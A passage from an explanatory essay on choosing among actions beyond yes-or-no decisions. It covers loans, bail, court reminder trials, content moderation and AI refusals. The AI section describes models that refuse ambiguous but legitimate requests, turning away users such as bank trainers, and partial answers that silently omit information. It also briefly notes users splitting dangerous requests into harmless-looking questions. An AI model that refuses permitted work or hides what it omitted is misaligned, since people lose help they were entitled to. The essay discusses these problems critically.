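- the tool's recommendation
- any provisional decision, and the final one with all its terms
- the officer's reason for an override
- whether the applicant accepted the offer, and how she repaid

Loan decisions are made before repayment can be measured, so within a few months the lender can compare approvals, amounts and prices across the four groups of officers. It can also make these comparisons separately for men and women or for other groups of applicants. If the scores don't change any decisions, a more accurate model probably won't help until the lender finds out why officers ignore the scores. If decisions change but repayment doesn't improve, the problem may be the offers.

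Repayment takes longer to measure, and the lender can't observe it for applicants whom an officer rejects against the tool's advice, a problem known as selective labels. As a result, the lender would judge officers' overrides only by the loans they approved against that advice. To avoid this, it could approve a small random share of the applicants rejected against the tool's advice, if it can bear the losses and the loans are unlikely to harm the borrowers.

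A lender with three officers is too small for this trial. It can still ask them to write down a provisional decision before they see each score, and count how often they change it.

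## Bail, content moderation and AI refusals

A lender should ask which actions exist, what its model predicts, what each action causes and who uses the result. The same questions apply to courts, social media platforms and AI developers whenever someone reduces their decisions to "release or detain", "remove or keep" or "comply or refuse".

### Bail: the options between release and jail

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides what happens to the defendant until the case ends. According to Liu and colleagues, over 60% of the US population lives in places that use risk assessment tools, which predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime. Liu and colleagues list four options for the judge: release without conditions, release with conditions such as supervision, money bail, and detention.

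The name of an action can be misleading. If a judge sets bail at $1,000, a defendant who has the money goes home and one who doesn't goes to jail, but a dataset that records only "bail set" would have the same entry for both. Skemer, Redcross and Bloom (2020) report in *Pursuing Pretrial Justice Through an Alternative to Bail* that US jails hold nearly half a million people awaiting the outcome of their cases on any given day, many because they can't afford bail.

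Until 2016, judges in New York City mostly chose between setting bail and releasing people without conditions, a city official told the Gotham Gazette. That year the city added Supervised Release, in which defendants checked in regularly with a case manager, who reminded them of court dates and could connect them to social services. Skemer and colleagues compared defendants just above and just below the risk score that determined eligibility, much as other researchers compared borrowers on either side of a credit-score cut-off.

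The program sharply reduced money bail and detention. Defendants in the program spent about twice as long subject to court rules, because their cases took longer and they spent less of that time in jail. Even so, they weren't significantly more likely to get a warrant for missing court, and the program didn't significantly increase new arrests over nine months.

However, the new option also replaced release without conditions, about as often as it replaced bail. Suppose judges used to set bail for 50 of 100 defendants and release the other 50 without conditions. If they now supervise 50, taking 25 from each group, half of the people under supervision would previously have been released without conditions. Criminologists call this "net widening". It wasn't widespread in New York at the time, because defense lawyers decided whom to put forward and fewer than 10% of defendants with eligible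 charges were considered. A lender could have a similar problem if it introduced a $6,000 loan for people it used to reject, and its officers began offering it to people who used to get $10,000.

The value of an option therefore depends on what it replaces. Rivera (2022), in *Release, Detain, or Surveil?*, studied electronic monitoring, often with an ankle bracelet, in Cook County, Illinois, where defendants were assigned to stricter or more lenient judges more or less by chance. Compared with release, monitoring reduced missed court dates and low-level crime but led to new cases for violating bond conditions. Compared with detention, it increased low-level misconduct before trial, but defendants had better case outcomes and committed less serious crime later. Rivera concludes that monitoring is probably an adequate substitute for jail, but may not prevent enough serious crime to justify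 using it on people whom judges would otherwise release.

### Why a risk score can't say what would help

Some things that affect whether a defendant comes to court are up to people other than the judge. The court clerk can send a reminder, the police can hand out a clearer form, and a public defender's office can arrange a ride.

Suppose Iris, Jack and Kira each have a 30% risk of missing court, so a perfectly calibrated risk score would be the same for all three. Iris tends to forget appointments, Jack has nobody to look after his children, and Kira is thinking about leaving the state. A text message might help Iris and childcare might help Jack, while Kira may need supervision or more.

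The score reflects what the court was doing when it collected the data, just as a default estimate reflects the loans a lender used to make. In *Automated reminders reduce incarceration for missed court dates*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2025) point out that many risk tools learned from court dates for which nobody sent reminders, so they may overestimate the risk for people who now get them. If reminders cut missed dates by a fifth, a defendant with a predicted risk of 30% has an actual risk of 24%. A judge who sets bail when the predicted risk is above 25% would set it for her, even though reminders have brought her risk below that threshold.

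### What happened when courts sent reminders

In New York City, about 40% of people summoned to court for low-level offenses, such as drinking in public, used to miss their court dates. The summons form listed the defendant's height, weight and hair color, but put the court date near the bottom and mentioned the arrest warrant for missing court only on the back. In two studies, Fishbane, Aurelie Ouss and Anuj Shah tested whether people missed court because they had overlooked or forgotten this information (*Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court*, 2020).

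The first study tested a new form with the date at the top and the warning about a warrant in bold on the front. Police officers switched when they used up their old pads or a supervisor handed out new ones, so the researchers compared people who got an officer's last old forms with people who got the same officer's first new ones. The new form cut missed court dates by 6.2 percentage points, from 47%.

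The second study added text messages for people who already had the new form. About 11% of them, or 23,243 people, had given a phone number. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive no texts or three texts, sent seven days, three days and one day before court. Of those who received no texts, 37.9% missed their court date.

| Content of the texts, besides the date and place | Reduction in missed dates |
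|---|---|
| Suggestions for planning, such as setting an alarm | 6.0 points |
| A warning that missing court leads to a warrant | 8.9 points |
| A mix of both | 9.9 points |

Fishbane and her co-authors also surveyed people about why defendants miss court. Members of the public tended to think it was deliberate, and those who thought so were less likely to support reminders. Prosecutors, defense lawyers and other professionals were more likely to think it was unintentional. People's beliefs about what causes a problem can thus lead them to rule out an option before anyone tests it.

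A larger experiment, Emanuel and Ho's *Tripping through Hoops* (2022), had a similar result. A court in a mid-sized US metropolitan area randomly assigned 31,372 people, mostly with traffic cases, to get text reminders or not. Texts sent 14 days, 7 days and 1 day ahead cut missed court dates by 39%, from 21% to about 13%. Half of the people who got texts could also exchange texts with court staff, but this made little difference to attendance.

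Later evidence was weaker. In 2021, the court in rural Shasta County, California, sent people a single text three days before their court dates. J-PAL's *The Effect of Text Message Reminders on Failure to Appear in Court* reports that the rate of missed dates among 1,096 people with housing fell by 5.3 percentage points, from 49.5%. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues list this result as not statistically significant (p = 0.08), meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 8% of the time if the texts had no effect.

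Among 363 homeless people in the same county, the texts had no effect. Only 35% of those assigned a text received one, compared with 55% of people with housing. Those who received it didn't miss significantly fewer court dates. People with housing who weren't assigned a text still got the court's usual automated voice message, so that part of the trial compared two kinds of reminder.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues then ran a trial with 5,709 clients of the public defender in Santa Clara County, California, including people charged with felonies. Clients received texts seven days, three days and one day before a court date, in English, Spanish or Vietnamese. The share who got a warrant at their first court date fell from 12.1% to 9.7%.

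| Trial | People | Rounds of texts | Missed court, no texts | Missed court, texts | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, 2016–17 | 23,243 | 3 | 37.9% | 29.9% | Yes |
| A trial in 2017 | 946 | 1 | 22.5% (warrants) | 24.3% (warrants) | No |
| Mid-sized US area, 2018–19 | 31,372 | 3 | 21% | 13% | Yes |
| Shasta County, people with housing, 2021 | 1,096 | 1 | 49.5% | 44.2% | No |
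| Santa Clara County, 2022–23 | 5,709 | 3 | 12.1% (warrants) | 9.7% (warrants) | Yes |

The trials with clear results sent three rounds of texts, while the two without clear results sent one. The number of texts might matter, but those two trials were also the smallest, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also list a trial of 10,228 defendants that found a two-point drop and just missed statistical significance. Reminders probably help many defendants, but a court with bad phone records shouldn't expect New York's results.

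Police in New Zealand also tested a simpler paper bail notice at six stations. The Behavioural Insights Team, which helped design it, reports that attendance rose from 84% to 88%.

### Does attending court keep people out of jail?

A missed court date is itself a proxy measure. Defendants and taxpayers may care more about whether court date reminders keep people out of jail, and the two studies that could test this have conflicting results.

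Emanuel and Ho used the random assignment of texts to estimate the effects of missing court. In the more serious cases, where missing court leads to a warrant, they found no increase in new cases or jail bookings. Many people cleared their warrants through an administrative procedure, at a time they chose. In lower-level cases, where missing court leads to an automatic conviction, it increased the fines and fees people paid by about $80, or 60%.

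In Santa Clara, text reminders reduced the share of clients jailed for missing court from 6.6% to 5.2%, though the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.6 points. At the estimated reduction, the court would have to remind about 71 people to keep one out of jail. The texts cost about 60 cents per defendant per case, so reminding 71 people with one case each would cost around $43. The studies' results may differ because the cases in Emanuel and Ho's sample were less serious, or because people there could clear a warrant more easily.

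In the Santa Clara trial, replies to text messages also predicted court attendance without showing how to improve it. The texts asked clients to confirm that they would attend. Of those who confirmed, 2.9% got a warrant at their first court date, compared with 16.8% of those who didn't. This difference would be very useful in a risk model. But people who reply to texts may just be more organized, so pressing everyone to reply might achieve nothing. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues say their trial can't establish whether it would help.

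### Free travel and help that nobody uses

Lack of transport is an obvious barrier to attending court, but the one randomized trial of travel subsidies had disappointing results. In *Can transportation subsidies reduce failures to appear in criminal court?*, Brough, Freedman and colleagues (2022) gave transit cards to defendants leaving jail in Seattle on randomly chosen days. The cards held either $15 or two to three months of free travel.

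People with cards missed their first pretrial hearing 47% of the time, compared with 42% for those without, a difference that chance could explain. Half of the $15 cards were empty within 22 days, while the average hearing was 27 days away. The longer passes didn't have that problem and defendants used them a lot, but they had no clear effect on attendance either.

The trial was too small to rule out a benefit from transport help. The researchers had planned to include 4,000 people, but COVID-19 stopped them at 468. The results are compatible with the longer pass reducing missed hearings by as much as 15 percentage points. Even then, preventing one missed hearing would cost at least $500.

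"Transport help" can also mean several things. Hennepin County, Minnesota, has offered free rides directly to court, according to the Safety and Justice Challenge, and Tulsa's public defender has used two-way texts that connect clients to a case manager who can help with transport. A ride to the courthouse on the morning of the hearing might work better than a bus pass.

People may also not know that help is available. The court in Emanuel and Ho's study already let people reschedule a first hearing, apply to pay in installments and use free childcare. Very few rescheduled or used payment plans until they received texts explaining that they could. A list of actions based on the court's rules would have included all three options, unlike a typical defendant's list.

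### Better predictions or more help?

An agency with a limited budget might spend it on a better model or on helping more people. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) compares these options by the share of the worst-off people whom the agency selects for a closer look.

One test of this used records of German jobseekers. About 15% were out of work for more than a year, the legal definition of long-term unemployment in Germany. The model explained 15% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, which is typical for predictions about people's lives.

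In a town with 1,000 jobseekers, about 150 would become long-term unemployed. An agency that used this model to select 100 people would find about 42 of the 150. If it selected 250, it would find about 84. It would have to select around 400 to find three-quarters of the 150.

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues summarize the choice with a ratio:

Prediction-access ratio = gain from selecting more people / gain from predicting better

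Suppose the ratio is 2, meaning that extra places find twice as many additional people as an equal-sized improvement in the model. If the places cost €150,000 and the better model costs €100,000, the agency should pay for the places, because they cost only 1.5 times as much. In the paper's mathematical model, the ratio is at least 1 under the conditions in which most such programs operate. Better prediction finds more people mainly when the existing model explains almost nothing, or when it is already nearly perfect and the agency has about as many places as there are people in need.

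A simpler model can also be good enough. A decision tree that fits on a sheet of paper found only 1% to 8% fewer of the worst-off people than the complex model did.

This result depends on the assumption that selecting someone who doesn't need help does no harm. That is reasonable for a court reminder or a meeting with a job adviser. Text reminders cost 60 cents a case, so a court can send them to everyone with a phone number without predicting who needs one. But the assumption is false for detention, where every unnecessary selection puts someone in jail, so this study is not a reason for a court to detain more people instead of improving its predictions.

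The measure also counts people as soon as the agency finds them, whether or not its help works. As with the effect rule for easing loan payments, the people at highest risk may not benefit most.

### Content moderation: more than remove or keep

Social media platforms often use a model to estimate whether a post breaks a rule, then remove posts that score above a threshold. But the decision also depends on how removal or another action would affect the post's author and readers, which the model doesn't predict.

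Eric Goldman, a law professor, catalogued dozens of actions besides removal in *Content Moderation Remedies* (2021). A platform can put a warning in front of a post, attach a correction, turn off comments or restrict the post to adults. It can leave the post up but stop recommending it. It can also act against the account, for example by suspending the right to post for a week or cutting off advertising income. Goldman argues that considering these alternatives can make moderation more effective and protect more speech.

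These actions suit different problems. A false claim about a new vaccine might need a correction, while a graphic war photograph might need a warning screen. A choice between removing and keeping a post is enough when someone posts another person's home address, because a label won't help and the platform should remove it.

There is good evidence that corrections reduce sharing. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, studied about 40,000 posts on X for which users had proposed corrections. They estimated what would have happened to each corrected post without its note by comparing it with a weighted combination of similar posts. After a note appeared, people shared the post about 46% less. Over the post's whole life, the reduction was only about 12%, because much of the sharing happened before the note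 appeared. The timing of a note is therefore part of the decision, as is the timing of a loan repayment or a court reminder.

A platform can also act before anything is published. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2022) reports a randomized experiment in which Twitter asked people to think again before posting a reply that its model had identified as offensive. People who could receive these prompts posted 6% fewer offensive tweets. The effect is small, but a prompt leaves the final choice to the user, so a mistaken one delays them by only a few seconds.

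The main objection to milder measures is that people may not be able to contest them. A user usually notices when a platform removes her post, but if it quietly stops recommending the post, she may think her followers have lost interest. A platform could also use such measures far more freely than removal because few people would complain.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users reasons when they restrict a post's visibility, including by demoting it. In July 2024, an Amsterdam court found that X had broken the law by restricting the visibility of Danny Mekić's account without properly explaining why. A right to an explanation helps users challenge hidden restrictions only if the platform admits to using them. An outside auditor could help by comparing how many people see similar posts.

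### AI refusals: judging the request or the answer

An AI model that answers questions must decide how to handle risky ones. Developers have commonly trained models to comply with acceptable requests and refuse the others, which means classifying each request as acceptable or not.

A choice between answering and refusing works well when a user states a harmful purpose, but many requests don't reveal their purpose. Suppose a user asks how scammers persuade people to hand over their bank passwords. She might be training bank staff or planning a scam. A model that can only answer or refuse risks either helping a scammer or turning away a trainer.

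OpenAI researchers proposed an alternative in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025). Their method judges the safety of the answer instead of classifying the user's intent. During training, an answer earns a reward based on its helpfulness multiplied by its safety, so an unsafe answer earns little however helpful it is. With invented scores between 0 and 1, three answers to the question about scams might compare like this:

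| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scam message ready to send | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| A refusal with no explanation | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| An account of common tricks and how to spot them | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The third answer is useful to the bank trainer and gives the scammer much less than he wanted. Like the $6,000 loan, it is an option that the yes-or-no question left out.

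OpenAI used the method in GPT-5, released in August 2025, and compared GPT-5 with o3, an earlier model trained to refuse. Because the two differ in many other ways, the researchers also ran a controlled experiment on models that differed in their safety training. In both comparisons, the new method made models safer, especially on requests that could serve good or bad purposes. The remaining unsafe answers were less severe, and the models were considerably more helpful.

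These tests compare answers and don't show what users did with them. A check on each answer alone could miss someone who asks ten harmless-looking questions and combines the answers into something dangerous. The method also relies on recognizing which details are dangerous. If the safety score is wrong, training will reward the wrong answer, much as a lender with a bad default estimate chose the 20% loan.

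Unlike a refusal, a partial answer can go unnoticed, which is also the weakness of quiet demotion. A nurse who asks about a dangerous drug dose could mistake a vague answer for a complete one. The model can avoid this by saying what it has omitted and, where possible, where she can find it.

### Where the comparison with lending breaks down

All three decisions also have the problem of selective labels. A court doesn't see whether detained defendants would have returned for trial. A platform can't observe how far a removed post would have spread, and an AI developer doesn't know what a user would have done with an answer she never got.

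The remedies for this problem are harder to apply to bail than to lending. A court can send reminders at random, much as a lender can approve a few extra applicants, but it can't reasonably jail people at random to measure the effects of jail. Researchers have to rely on accidents such as which judge hears a case, and they learn little that way about defendants whom every judge would treat the same.

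The lender's profit calculation also doesn't work for bail. A lender can charge more for a riskier loan, and it can treat a rejection as worth roughly zero to itself. No price makes detention a fair exchange, and the person in jail is legally presumed innocent. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues cite evidence that jail before trial reduces employment and increases later offending. A court still has to decide how much risk justifies detention, but it can't get the answer from a break-even formula.

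These decisions also differ in how easily people can avoid them. A loan applicant can decline an offer or try another lender. A social media user can move to another platform, though her followers may not come with her, and someone refused by one AI model can ask another. A defendant can't decline detention or choose a different court. Most loan applicants can ignore an unattractive new offer, but a court that adds a new form of supervision has to check how many of the people under it would otherwise have been released unsupervised.
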